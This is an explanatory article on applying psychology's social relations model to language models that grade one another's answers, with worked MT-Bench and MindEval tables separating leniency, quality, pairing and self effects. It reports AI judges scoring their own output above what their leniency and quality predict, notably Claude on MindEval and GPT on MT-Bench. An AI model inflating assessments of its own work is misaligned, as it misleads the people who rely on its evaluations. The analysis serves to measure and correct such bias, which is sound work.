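# The social relations model applied to AI judges that rate one another

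## How the model splits a rating into judge, target and pairing

The social relations model is a statistical model from the study of interpersonal perception, or how people see one another. Psychologists use it when the members of a group all rate each other. It divides each rating into a part that comes from the person rating, a part from the person rated, and a remainder specific to that pair. Larry La Voie and David Kenny developed the model in the late 1970s and named it after a former Harvard University department (Kenny, 2021). Their chapter presenting it came out in 1984.

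To use a large language model as a judge, a developer gives it a question, another model's answer and a scoring instruction, and it returns a number. Such judges may overrate their own output, but Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Play Favorites* that earlier studies often confused this bias with real differences in quality.

Suppose one language model gives another's answer 9 out of 10. The judge may be lenient and give nearly everything a 9. The answer may be good, in which case other judges would score it high too. Or this judge may score this target higher than the judge's usual leniency and the target's usual scores would predict. Telling these explanations apart requires scores from several judges for several targets, because even a thousand scores from one judge for one target could fit any of them.

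### The equation on a small table

The social relations model writes a rating as a sum:

rating = group mean + leniency + target effect + relationship effect + error

or, for judge *i* and target *j*,

$$y_{ij} = \mu + p_i + t_j + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The group mean is the average of all the ratings that members give one another. Leniency is how much higher or lower a judge scores targets in general than the other judges do. Psychologists call the judge a perceiver and leniency the perceiver effect. The target effect is how much higher or lower a target scores with judges in general than the other targets do. The relationship effect is what remains of one judge's rating of one target after subtracting the group mean, the judge's leniency and the target effect. Error is the part of a rating that would change if the same judge rated the same target again.

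In a hypothetical example, four language models, A to D, score one another's answers from 1 to 10. This is a round-robin design, in which every member of a group rates every other member.

| Judge | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6.33 |
| B | 9 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.00 |
| C | 6 | 5 | – | 5 | 5.33 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | 6.33 |
| Column mean | 7.67 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

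The group mean is 6. By the formula given further down, the leniencies of A, B, C and D are +1, 0, −1 and 0, and their target effects are +2, 0, −1 and −1. Now look at the two 8s. D's 8 for A is 6 + 0 + 2 + 0: an average judge, a strong target, and nothing particular to the pair. A's 8 for B is 6 + 1 + 0 + 1. B is a middling target that met a lenient judge, and A scored it a point higher than even that leniency predicts. (With one rating per pair, that last point could also be error.)

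The diagonal, where each model's rating of itself would go, is left empty on purpose. Suppose A gives its own answers a 10. If that 10 went into A's row and column averages, any favour A shows its own work would count partly as leniency and partly as quality, so those estimates would include the self-preference that a study may be trying to measure. TripleR, a program for round-robin data, therefore sets self-ratings to missing before it computes anything (Schönbrodt, Schmukle and Back, 2022, *Round robin analyses in R*).

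The self-rating is compared with the model's prediction once the other effects have been estimated. A's leniency and target effect predict 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 for A's rating of A, so a 10 leaves a self effect of +1. In *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, Kenny (2020) credits Virginia Kwan and colleagues, who in 2004 were writing about people who think they are cleverer than others, with the argument that both the leniency and target effects have to be removed. Measures that remove only one of them can give quite different answers.

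### Why plain row and column averages are biased

The diagonal is left out because no judge rates itself, so each judge rates a slightly different set of targets. A is the strongest of the four, and every judge except A rates it. A's own row holds only weaker models, which lowers its average for a reason unrelated to strictness. In the table, A and D have the same row mean, 6.33, although A is one point more lenient.

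The size of the distortion follows from a line of algebra. Target effects sum to zero over the group, so the *n* − 1 members other than *i* have an average target effect of −*t<sub>i</sub>*/(*n* − 1). The same holds for leniency. Relationship effects, as the method estimates them, cancel within each row and column. That leaves

$$\text{row mean}_i = \mu + p_i - \frac{t_i}{n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{column mean}_i = \mu + t_i - \frac{p_i}{n-1}$$

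For A the row mean is 6 + 1 − 2/3, which is the 6.33 in the table. These are two equations in two unknowns, and solving them for the leniency gives

$$\text{leniency}_i = \frac{(n-1)^2}{n(n-2)}\,\text{row mean}_i + \frac{n-1}{n(n-2)}\,\text{column mean}_i - \frac{n-1}{n-2}\,\text{grand mean}$$

With four members, the three weights are 9/8, 3/8 and 3/2. A's leniency is then 9/8 × 6.33 + 3/8 × 7.67 − 3/2 × 6 = 1, and D's is 9/8 × 6.33 + 3/8 × 5 − 3/2 × 6 = 0. The target effect uses the same formula with the row mean and the column mean swapped.

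Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives the ratings and estimated effects for a round robin of six people. The formula reproduces those effects, from 1.208 for the first person to 1.875 for the last. *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) compares the corrected estimate with the plain sum of a judge's ratings. Differences between targets add noise to the plain sum, in proportion to 1/(*n* − 1), but do not affect the corrected estimate.

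The bias in plain row and column means matters little in a large group. A judge's row mean is lowered by 1/53 of its own target effect in a group of 54, but by a quarter in a group of five. Studies of AI judges tend to use small groups and plain means. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), language models assess one another's answers. A judge's "generosity" is its average score for the other models, and a model's "peer score" is its average score from the others, with self-ratings excluded from both. A strong model will therefore look a little less generous than it is, and a lenient model will look a little weaker.

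A crossed design, in which every judge rates every target, avoids this problem. Whether or not the judges are also targets, the table has no missing cells, so plain averages are enough. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) took a similar approach with people, separating the effects of perceiver, target and their interaction in about 700,000 ratings of faces. If the judges are not also targets, however, there are no self-ratings, and researchers cannot test whether a judge rates others as they rate it. Generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, splits scores from crossed designs in much the same way as the social relations model. A block design, in which a group splits in two and each half rates the other, falls between the round-robin and crossed designs.

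### Variance components and the two kinds of reciprocity

Psychologists usually want to know how much leniency matters in general, rather than which member of a group was lenient, and they measure this by how widely leniency varies between judges. If all judges are equally lenient, leniency doesn't explain who gets a high score. The social relations model therefore yields three variance components, one each for leniency, target and relationship. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2020) show in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* that the variance of a single rating is the sum of these components.

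Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, gives assimilation as the common name for leniency variance, because a judge with a strong general tendency rates all targets similarly. Target variance is called consensus, and it is large when judges agree on which targets are above or below average. Leniency variance as a proportion of the total equals the correlation between one judge's ratings of two different targets (Kenny, 2021). By the same reasoning, the target share equals the correlation between two judges' ratings of the same target.

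The estimated leniencies vary more than the true ones because each estimate includes some of the relationship effects in its row and column. In Kenny's group of six, the estimated effects have a variance of 1.772. When the same data are treated as groups of five, the variance rises to 1.894, and with groups of four it rises to 2.112, although the variance among the people should not depend on group size. Subtracting the part due to relationship effects (.466 in the group of six) brings all three to 1.306. When the true leniency variance is close to zero, this subtraction may produce a negative estimate, which is usually set to zero.

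Round-robin data also contain two correlations. Generalized reciprocity is the correlation between members' leniency and their own target effects, which Kenny summarizes as "Are likers liked?" Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two relationship effects within a pair. It is positive if, when A rates B higher than their general tendencies predict, B tends to do the same for A. In 1980, Kenny and William Nasby used this distinction to defend the idea that people like those who like them, which had found little support in experiments. They found substantial reciprocity within pairs, but generalized reciprocity varied a good deal and averaged about zero.

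In the invented table, generalized reciprocity is strong, at .87, since the most lenient judge is also the best target. Correlating the plain row and column means would give only .40. The bias is always downward, because each plain mean contains a fraction of the other effect with its sign reversed. Dyadic reciprocity in the table is perfect. A and B give each other an extra point, as do C and D, while A and C take a point off each other's ratings, as do B and D.

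The two correlations need a different interpretation for language models. A model that scores unlabelled answers cannot favour another model for having rated it highly. Positive dyadic reciprocity would more likely mean that two models write alike and both score that style highly, as one would expect of models from the same developer. Negative generalized reciprocity would mean that better models grade more strictly.

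### Why a study needs repeated ratings

If each judge rates each target only once, no statistical technique can separate the relationship effect from error. Both are in the remainder left after subtracting the group mean, the judge's leniency and the target effect from the rating. Separating them requires replicates, which are repeated ratings of the same target by the same judge. The part of the remainder that recurs across replicates is the relationship effect, and the rest is error.

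The TripleR manual uses real data to show how much a second question can change the split. Fifty-four first-year students who had never met rated how much they liked each other. With one question about liking, leniency accounts for 19 percent of the variance, target for 12 percent and "relationship" for 69 percent. Adding a second, similar question as a replicate lowers the relationship share to 52 percent and shows that 21 percent is error. The leniency and target shares also fall slightly, because the program counts their unstable parts as error too. Most of the apparent pairing effect remains, but using only the first question would have overstated it by about a third.

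A person's reputation in a group (the target effect) is more stable over time than one member's private view of that person (the relationship effect). Kenny (2021) reports that in three studies of first impressions, relationship effects correlated only .27 on average between one occasion and the next. When Bernadette Park and Charles Judd had people meet for an hour on four successive days, the day-to-day correlation was .76 for relationship effects and .98 for target effects. A later study by Park and colleagues, of people who knew each other fairly well, found a correlation of .28 for relationship effects over nearly six months.

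### What people's ratings look like

Kenny calls the relationship component uniqueness. In the studies collected for the 2020 book, it accounts for 42 percent of the variance in ratings of personality traits and 57 percent in ratings of liking. It is almost always the largest of the three components for liking, and often the largest for traits. In *Interpersonal Perception*, Kenny reports that leniency explains about a quarter of the variance in trait judgments on average, and generally less for attraction.

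Similar proportions appear even where one might expect broad agreement. Kenny and Benjamin Meagher asked active church members how far each fellow member was a "spiritual model", someone to emulate. Target accounted for 27 percent of the variance in the ratings and relationship for 60 percent.

Ratings of performance can split differently from ratings of liking. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) analyses ratings of leadership in small task groups and estimates variances of 0.14 for the raters, 0.66 for the people rated and 0.58 for the pairs, or roughly 10, 47 and 42 percent. The pair figure includes error. Group members largely agreed on who led. Dyadic reciprocity was −.01, so a member who rated someone's leadership especially highly did not tend to receive an especially high rating from that person. Grading the quality of an answer seems closer to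 rating leadership than to rating liking, so if AI judges behaved like people, one might hope for a large target share and modest differences in leniency.

The first figures for AI judges are not so encouraging. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same texts on a range of qualities and split the variance in a crossed design. On average, 34.4 percent of the variance lay between texts (the target share), 33.4 percent between providers (leniency) and 32.2 percent in the remainder. The target share varied widely with the quality being scored. It was 74 percent for sentiment, or how positive or negative a text is, but only 4 percent for a measure of how specific the language was.

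*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) finds the same dependence on the question in tests of AI safety. The target affected scores more than the judge did when judges rated how concerning a model's behaviour was, but the judge mattered at least as much as the target when they rated how admirable it was. A judge's leniency therefore depends on the question, and a figure from one rating scale may not apply to another.

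### What changes when the raters are language models

Studies of AI judges differ from human studies most obviously in the number of raters. *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships* (Geukes, Breil and colleagues, 2019), a typical human study, put 311 students into 54 groups of four to six and had them rate each other at ten points in time. A study of AI judges usually has one group. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical conversations, uses eight models that both write and judge, and collects 1,600 judgments at each of four conversation lengths. With that many judgments, each model's leniency can be estimated very precisely, but there are still only eight leniencies.

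Kenny sets the minimum for a round robin at four members. Three members give six ratings, and fitting the mean, the leniencies and the target effects leaves only one free quantity. It always takes opposite signs in the two directions of a pair, so the data would show perfect negative reciprocity whatever ratings the members gave.

The estimates remain rough above that minimum. For the 54 students, TripleR gives a reliability of .94 for the leniency estimates and .90 for the target effects, where 1 would mean no noise. With the same variances, the reliability formula gives about .71 and .60 for a group of ten, and .51 and .39 for a group of five. Language models can make up part of this loss by rating many answers per pair, which shrinks the error. But more answers don't reduce true relationship effects, which do not average out when each model has only four partners.

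The raters are also not a random sample, because researchers choose language models that are current, affordable and well known. The social relations model nevertheless treats judges and targets as draws from a wider population, and its variance components describe that population. *Same Text, Different Numbers* makes this assumption explicitly for its seven providers. When the judges are not a random sample, a single unusual one can determine the result. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with three judges, found self-preference concentrated in the Google judge and negligible or not statistically significant in the other two. Replacing the Google judge would change the panel's average. For AI panels, it therefore makes more sense to report each judge's leniency and self effect by name than to generalize from their spread, although the psychologists who built the method had the opposite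 priorities.

The standard equations let the two relationship effects within a pair correlate but assume that all other pairs are independent. This assumption may not hold for models from one developer, which may share training data, methods and style, and so may share their leniencies and their preferences among targets. A preference for models from the same developer can also be mistaken for quality. If three models in a panel of eight come from the same company and overrate one another, each of them receives two inflated scores out of seven, which raises its target effect. Removing the diagonal, which holds each model's rating of itself, does not correct this, because the inflated scores are ratings of other models.

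One remedy is to refit the model without the ratings between related AI models, as *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) did in a study of how judges react to seeing other agents' messages. Removing those ratings did not change the direction of the judge's reaction in any of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) instead compares each judge's preference for a related model with human labels and with six control judges.

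Language models are better suited than people to repeated ratings, because people remember their earlier answers and may stop taking part. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times each, and 44.7 percent of the variance in scores lay between repetitions on the same question. A researcher who collected only one score per answer from those judges would find large "relationship effects" that were mostly chance.

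Rerunning a judge on the same answer gives a more precise estimate of how it scores that answer, but does not reduce its bias. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, accounts for 38 to 100 percent of the variation across repetitions, depending on the judge. At temperature zero, a judge gives nearly the same score every time. Changing the temperature hardly affected leniency. If the target is a language model rather than a single answer, new questions are more useful than reruns, because a judge's extra point for one essay may be specific to that essay.

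A further complication is score spread, which is how widely a judge separates good targets from bad ones. The equation gives each judge a single number that shifts all of its ratings up or down, but it has no term for a judge that stretches the scale. Suppose a judge exaggerates every difference by half. It rates a target three points above average when other judges rate it two points above, and the equation assigns the extra point to the relationship effect. If the target is the judge's own output, the extra point looks like self-preference. A strong model that stretches the scale would therefore seem to favour itself, while a weak model with the same habit would seem to underrate its own work. This could happen in practice, because *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* found low agreement between judges on identical answers and suggests that they may use the five-point scale differently.

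Research on language models has started to cite the social relations model, but no published work appears to fit the full model, with both reciprocities, to AI judges. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents debate and compared their public statements with their off-the-record ones. The study cites Kenny and La Voie's chapter as background to the notation but estimates no leniencies or target effects. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) comes close to fitting the full model. Its statistical model has terms for the severity of each of ten judges, the quality of the work under review and self-rating.

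## Five models score one another on MT-Bench and MindEval

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the same questions and grade all the answers, including their own. The models were Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 7B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because every model rates every model, the results form the round robin that the social relations model needs, with self-ratings on the diagonal. The paper does not fit that model to its data, but it reports the average score each judge gave each target. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from those averages.

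MT-Bench, one of the study's two benchmarks, tests general conversation with 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and a judge scores each turn from 1 to 10. Each model answered every question ten times and all five judges scored every answer, so each average in the table is based on 800 scores. Judges are in rows, as in the invented example (the study has them in columns). Self-ratings are in bold, and the row and column means exclude them.

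| Judge | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | **8.02** | 7.87 | 7.91 | 8.02 | 7.96 | 7.94 |
| Llama | 8.39 | **8.71** | 8.81 | 8.98 | 9.06 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 6.09 | 6.90 | **8.67** | 8.20 | 7.91 | 7.28 |
| Gemini | 7.16 | 8.58 | 9.71 | **9.88** | 9.62 | 8.77 |
| Claude | 5.99 | 7.26 | 8.49 | 8.68 | **8.52** | 7.61 |
| Column mean | 6.91 | 7.65 | 8.73 | 8.47 | 8.64 | 8.08 |

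### From the averages to the effects

With five members, the weights in the leniency formula are 16/15 for the row mean, 4/15 for the column mean and 4/3 for the grand mean. Qwen's leniency is therefore 16/15 × 7.94 + 4/15 × 6.91 − 4/3 × 8.08 = −0.46. Swapping the row and column means gives Qwen's target effect, −1.29. Qwen's predicted self-rating is 8.08 − 0.46 − 1.29 = 6.33. Its actual self-rating is 8.02, so its self effect is +1.69. The same steps for the other four give this table.

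| Model | Leniency | Target effect | Predicted self-rating | Self-rating | Self effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.46 | −1.29 | 6.33 | 8.02 | +1.69 |
| Llama | +0.67 | −0.26 | 8.48 | 8.71 | +0.23 |
| GPT | −0.68 | +0.48 | 7.87 | 8.67 | +0.80 |
| Gemini | +0.84 | +0.60 | 9.52 | 9.88 | +0.36 |
| Claude | −0.36 | +0.47 | 8.19 | 8.52 | +0.33 |

Correcting for the missing diagonal changes which model ranks first. By plain column means, GPT leads with 8.73, followed by Claude (8.64) and Gemini (8.47). Gemini is the most lenient judge, and its scores raise the means of GPT and Claude but not its own, which excludes its score of itself. The target effects adjust for this and rank Gemini first, as does the average over all five judges.

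The five leniency estimates have a variance of 0.49. About 0.08 of that comes from relationship effects, so the leniency variance is 0.41. The same correction gives a target variance of 0.56, and relationship effects and error together have a variance of 0.24. Judges therefore account for about 34 percent of the total variance, targets for 46 percent and the remainder for 20 percent. Little of the remainder can be error. Zhu and colleagues estimate the residual variance of a single score at between 0.56 and 1.49, and averaging over 80 questions reduces it to below 0.02, even if the ten answers to each question are treated as one observation.

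Generalized reciprocity is close to zero, at about .08, so lenient judges were rated about the same as strict ones. Dyadic reciprocity is about .80. *TripleR*, by Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle, gives typical values for liking between people of .26 among short-term acquaintances and .61 among long-term ones. Because of how the judges use the scale, the table does not support either of its apparent findings, that a weak model greatly overrates itself and that pairs of models return favourable ratings more reliably than long-term acquaintances do.

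### Three measures of self-preference

For decades, psychologists used two simpler measures of self-preference. In Kenny's example, Kim may think she is more intelligent than other people, or more intelligent than other people think she is. The social-comparison measure is the self-rating minus the person's ratings of others, and it follows Leon Festinger's 1954 theory that people judge themselves against those around them. The self-insight measure is the self-rating minus others' ratings of the person, and it goes back to Gordon Allport's 1937 writing on how well people know themselves.

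The choice mattered because psychologists disagreed about whether an inflated view of oneself is healthy. Those who relied on social comparison tended to find self-enhancers happy and well adjusted, while those who relied on self-insight tended to find them narcissistic and not much liked. In 2004, Virginia Kwan and colleagues argued that the two groups were measuring different things, and proposed the self effect to settle the dispute.

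A few lines of algebra show what goes wrong with the older measures. Write the self-rating as

$$y_{ii} = \mu + p_i + t_i + s_i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the self effect. Subtracting the row mean or the column mean, by the formulas for a table without its diagonal, gives

$$\text{social comparison}_i = s_i + \frac{n}{n-1}\,t_i \qquad\qquad \text{self-insight}_i = s_i + \frac{n}{n-1}\,p_i$$

The social-comparison measure includes the model's own quality as well as its self-preference, and the self-insight measure includes the model's leniency as well as its self-preference. With five models, the multiplier is 1.25.

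| Model | Social comparison | Self-insight | Self effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.08 | +1.11 | +1.69 |
| Llama | −0.10 | +1.06 | +0.23 |
| GPT | +1.40 | −0.06 | +0.80 |
| Gemini | +1.11 | +1.41 | +0.36 |
| Claude | +0.92 | −0.12 | +0.33 |

GPT shows the most self-bias by social comparison, Gemini by self-insight, and Qwen by the self effect. GPT looks heavily biased by social comparison but slightly modest by self-insight, although both use the same self-rating of 8.67. The other models rate it highly (a high target effect), which raises its social comparison by 0.60, and it judges strictly, which lowers its self-insight figure by 0.86. Qwen's low target effect almost exactly cancels its self effect in the social-comparison column.

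The choice of measure also changed the findings in studies of people. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias* (Kwan, John and colleagues, 2008) compared the approaches in four studies. The link between social comparison and good adjustment disappeared after controlling for the target effect. People whom others rated highly were better adjusted, and under the social-comparison measure this had looked like an effect of self-enhancement. But *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) pooled 299 samples with 126,916 participants and still found a positive relation between self-enhancement and personal adjustment, which covers life satisfaction, mood and depression.

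Zhu and colleagues report each judge's bias toward a target as the judge's score for that target minus the average of all five judges' scores for it. When a judge scores itself, this bias is four-fifths of the self-insight measure or, equivalently, leniency plus four-fifths of the self effect. A strict judge that favours itself can therefore appear unbiased. GPT's bias toward itself on MT-Bench is −0.05.

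Including self-ratings (the diagonal) in the averages also distorts the ratings of other models. Zhu and colleagues note that GPT and Claude penalize Qwen, at −1.04 and −1.14, and say the harshest interactions occur between models of mismatched ability. The social relations model splits GPT's −1.04 into −0.68 for GPT's general strictness, −0.34 because Qwen's generous self-rating raised the average used for comparison, and only −0.02 for the relationship effect, which is anything particular to GPT and Qwen. Claude's −1.14 includes a larger relationship effect of −0.44.

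### Qwen's narrow score spread

Qwen's self effect of +1.69 is more than twice the next largest. Qwen also ties with Gemini for first place in its own ratings, although the panel ranks it last. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern consistent with self-preference. But Qwen's ratings give almost no information about which models are better, because its five averages lie between 7.87 and 8.02, and the 95 percent margin on each is 0.15 to 0.18 for a run with one answer per question.

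Qwen's ratings are flat even when it rates other models. GPT scores Llama 1.30 points below Gemini, and Claude scores Llama 1.42 points below Gemini, but Qwen's scores for the two differ by only 0.15. If Qwen hardly separates Llama from Gemini, there is no reason to expect it to separate its own weak answers from Gemini's either. The additive model nevertheless applies the same target effect for Qwen, −1.29 points, to every judge's ratings, including Qwen's ratings of itself.

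The same fault produces the apparent mutual favours. These are the relationship effects left over from the additive fit:

| Judge | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | – | +0.51 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Llama | +0.93 | – | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| GPT | −0.02 | −0.23 | – | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini | −0.47 | −0.08 | +0.31 | – | +0.23 |
| Claude | −0.44 | −0.20 | +0.29 | +0.36 | – |

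Qwen and Llama rate each other above expectation and the other three models below it, while GPT, Gemini and Claude do the reverse, and all 20 cells fit this pattern. Differences in how widely the judges spread their scores can produce this pattern, so it isn't good evidence that models with downloadable weights favor each other over proprietary ones. Llama, like Qwen, uses a narrow band of the scale. Its scores for the others run from 8.39 to 9.06, while Gemini's run from 7.16 to 9.71. A judge with a narrow spread scores weak targets above expectation and strong ones below it, and a judge with a wide spread does the opposite. Qwen and Llama are the two narrow judges and also the two weakest targets, so each appears to give the other a bonus.

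### A slope for each judge

The repair is to let each judge stretch or compress the target effects:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + p_i + b_i\,t_j + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The new number *b<sub>i</sub>* is the judge's slope. A judge with a slope of 1 reproduces the differences between targets at their average size, a judge with a slope of 2 doubles them, and a judge with a slope of 0 gives every target the same score. Multiplying all the slopes by a constant and dividing the target effects by it would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the slopes are set to average 1. Leniency now describes how a judge scores an average target.

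To fit the equation, start with the additive target effects and draw a regression line through each judge's four ratings of the other models. Then hold the five lines fixed and re-estimate the target effects, and repeat until the numbers settle. The diagonal stays out of the calculation, as before. On MT-Bench this gives:

| Model | Slope | Self effect without slopes | Self effect with slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
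| Qwen | 0.13 | +1.69 | +0.26 |
| Llama | 0.35 | +0.23 | +0.04 |
| GPT | 1.26 | +0.80 | +0.72 |
| Gemini | 1.65 | +0.36 | −0.10 |
| Claude | 1.61 | +0.33 | +0.12 |

The sum of squared errors in the 20 off-diagonal cells falls from 2.48 to 0.07, a drop of 97 percent. This model has four more parameters, but if the additive model's residuals were noise, those parameters would be expected to remove only about a third of the error. Almost everything that the additive model assigned to particular pairings was score spread, and the alliance disappears once the model accounts for that spread.

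The additive model uses *t<sub>j</sub>* where a judge with its own slope contributes *b<sub>i</sub>t<sub>j</sub>*, and the difference, (*b<sub>i</sub>* − 1)*t<sub>j</sub>*, ends up in the relationship effect. The product of the two differences in a pair is (*b<sub>i</sub>* − 1)*t<sub>i</sub>* times (*b<sub>j</sub>* − 1)*t<sub>j</sub>*. For these five models (*b<sub>i</sub>* − 1)*t<sub>i</sub>* is always positive, because the three better targets have steep slopes and the two worse ones have shallow slopes. Every pair therefore looks reciprocal, which is why the distortion took the form of favours. The same quantity enters each model's self effect, so all five looked more self-preferring than they were. For Qwen it is −0.87 × −1.10, or about +0.96. The rest of Qwen's fall from +1.69 to +0.26 comes from the revised estimates of its leniency and target effect.

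GPT's self effect hardly changes, and it is the only finding of self-preference on MT-Bench that holds up. GPT gives itself 8.67 and its next-highest score, 8.20, to Gemini, while Gemini and Claude as judges both put Gemini ahead or Claude close behind. If the target effects are treated as known, the scatter around the fitted lines implies a standard error of about 0.1 for GPT and 0.2 for Qwen. Qwen's is larger because Qwen is much weaker than the other models it rated, so predicting its self-rating means extending its fitted line well beyond the data. Qwen's self effect of +0.26 is therefore compatible with no self-preference.

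The slope model can still miss self-bias when scores are near the top of the scale. As a judge, Gemini gives GPT 9.71 and Claude 9.62 out of 10, and the model predicts that it will rate itself 9.98. However biased Gemini is, its self-rating can exceed that prediction by at most 0.02. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that scores are bounded and discrete, and that a linear model can go wrong near the ends of a scale. They keep the linear model because the alternative, a cumulative-link model, has no simple formula for splitting the variance.

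Statisticians who work with votes rather than scores have arrived at the same repair. In a vote, a judge sees two answers and picks one. Leniency then drops out, because it would add the same amount to both, but the slope remains. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, model the probability that judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j* as

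$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

where *s* is a model's quality and γ is the judge's discrimination, which plays the role of the slope. With γ equal to 1 for every judge, this is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the standard way to turn votes into a ranking. A judge with γ near zero votes almost at random, and the method gives its votes little weight. In simulations with unequal judges, the standard model's 95 percent confidence intervals missed the true scores more and more often as votes accumulated, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate. Xu and colleagues also warn against taking γ for accuracy. It measures how sharply a judge follows the ranking that the panel produces, and a panel can be wrong. The same caution applies to Gemini's slope of 1.65.

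*Who can we trust?* (2026) fits a similar discrimination parameter for each judge, and in one variant a separate parameter for each judge on each aspect of quality. That variant would make sense if score spread, like leniency, depends on what the judges are rating. Qwen is not the only judge that barely discriminates, since others appear in a dataset of story selections.

A slope can't represent every disagreement, however. Suppose a coding expert prefers a terse, correct program to a polished one with a fatal bug, and two general-purpose judges prefer the polished one. All three may discriminate equally sharply. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, use this case to argue for a model with three parts: a consensus ranking, each judge's sensitivity to it (averaging 1, as above), and a residual for affinities between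 particular judges and targets. In their example, the pooled votes favour the buggy program about 69 percent of the time, and collecting more votes would only make this result look more certain. The residual corresponds to the part of the relationship effect that the slope doesn't explain.

On a set of MT-Bench votes, Yu and colleagues found that slopes alone predicted held-out votes no better than the standard model did, at 70 percent each, while the full model, which adds the residual, reached 76 percent. In the table of average scores from *CyclicJudge*, the residual adds little beyond the slopes, perhaps because averages over 80 questions hide disagreements about single answers. Yu and colleagues treat any self-preference their method finds as a hypothesis to check, which seems right. If slopes are fitted to a table that includes the diagonal, where each model scores itself, a strong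 model that overrates itself widens the spread of its own scores, and the fit counts part of that favouritism as sensitivity to quality.

### A different model favours itself on MindEval

MindEval, the study's other benchmark, simulates mental health support. Each of its 50 scenarios is a ten-turn session with an artificial patient, and the judge gives a composite score from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Each model completed every scenario five times. The table below shows the average scores, again with judges in rows and self-ratings in bold.

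| Judge | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | **3.26** | 3.70 | 4.04 | 3.90 | 3.86 |
| Llama | 3.38 | **4.29** | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.67 |
| GPT | 2.32 | 3.16 | **3.76** | 3.63 | 4.05 |
| Gemini | 1.69 | 3.00 | 3.95 | **3.91** | 4.72 |
| Claude | 1.74 | 2.85 | 3.39 | 3.31 | **4.84** |

The judges agree much more here. Targets account for about 65 percent of the variance, judges for 21 percent and the remainder for 14 percent. Dyadic reciprocity falls to about .30. The estimates for each model also look quite different from those on MT-Bench:

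| Model | Leniency | Target effect | Self effect without slopes | Slope | Self effect with slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.05 | −1.22 | +0.91 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| Llama | +0.70 | −0.16 | +0.23 | 0.79 | +0.25 |
| GPT | −0.12 | +0.42 | −0.06 | 1.01 | +0.09 |
| Gemini | −0.11 | +0.29 | +0.21 | 1.77 | −0.01 |
| Claude | −0.53 | +0.68 | +1.17 | 1.23 | +0.97 |

Claude gives itself 4.84 and nobody else more than 3.39. The other judges also rate Claude highly, and all but Qwen put it first, so its quality explains some of that gap. The additive model accounts for Claude's quality and strictness and still leaves +1.17 unexplained. Adding slopes reduces this only to about +1.0, on a scale four points wide. This estimate extrapolates Claude's line beyond the other targets it rated, since none of them is as good as Claude. But to explain the self-rating without any self-preference, Claude's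 ratings would have to rise with quality about three times as steeply above GPT's level as below it. That is possible, though nothing in the other judges' rows suggests it.

The published bias figure for Claude is much smaller, +0.41, because it still includes Claude's strictness. Zhu and colleagues note that it is the only positive entry in Claude's row. Because four of the five judges produce the same ranking, they also suggest that MindEval's detailed rubric may reduce stylistic self-preference. Claude's self effect counts against that explanation. Three other judges already rank Claude first, so its self-preference widens its lead without changing the order, and the ranking can stay stable even when a judge's self-rating is very biased.

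Qwen's row supports the diagnosis of a narrow spread. Zhu and colleagues count Qwen as self-preferring on both benchmarks because it exceeds the panel's average by more when rating itself than when rating the others. Yet on MindEval Qwen gives itself the lowest score in its row, 0.44 below Llama, which would be unlikely if it generally overrated its own work. With a slope of 0.20, the expected gap is even smaller, so Qwen's self effect becomes −0.35.

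GPT favours itself only on MT-Bench, and Claude almost only on MindEval. A conclusion about either model drawn from one benchmark would therefore not have held on the other. The averages do not explain the difference. Claude may conduct therapy sessions in a way that fits its own reading of the rubric, and so favour itself without recognising its own work.

Leniency is no more stable across the two benchmarks. Llama is lenient on both and Claude is strict on both, but Gemini goes from the most lenient judge on MT-Bench to about average on MindEval. Zhu and colleagues describe Gemini as one of the harshest judges on MindEval, but its slope of 1.77 suggests instead that it spreads its scores widely. It gives Qwen 1.69, the lowest score in the table, and Claude 4.72, a higher score than Claude gets from any judge except itself.

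### Rotating judges across the answers

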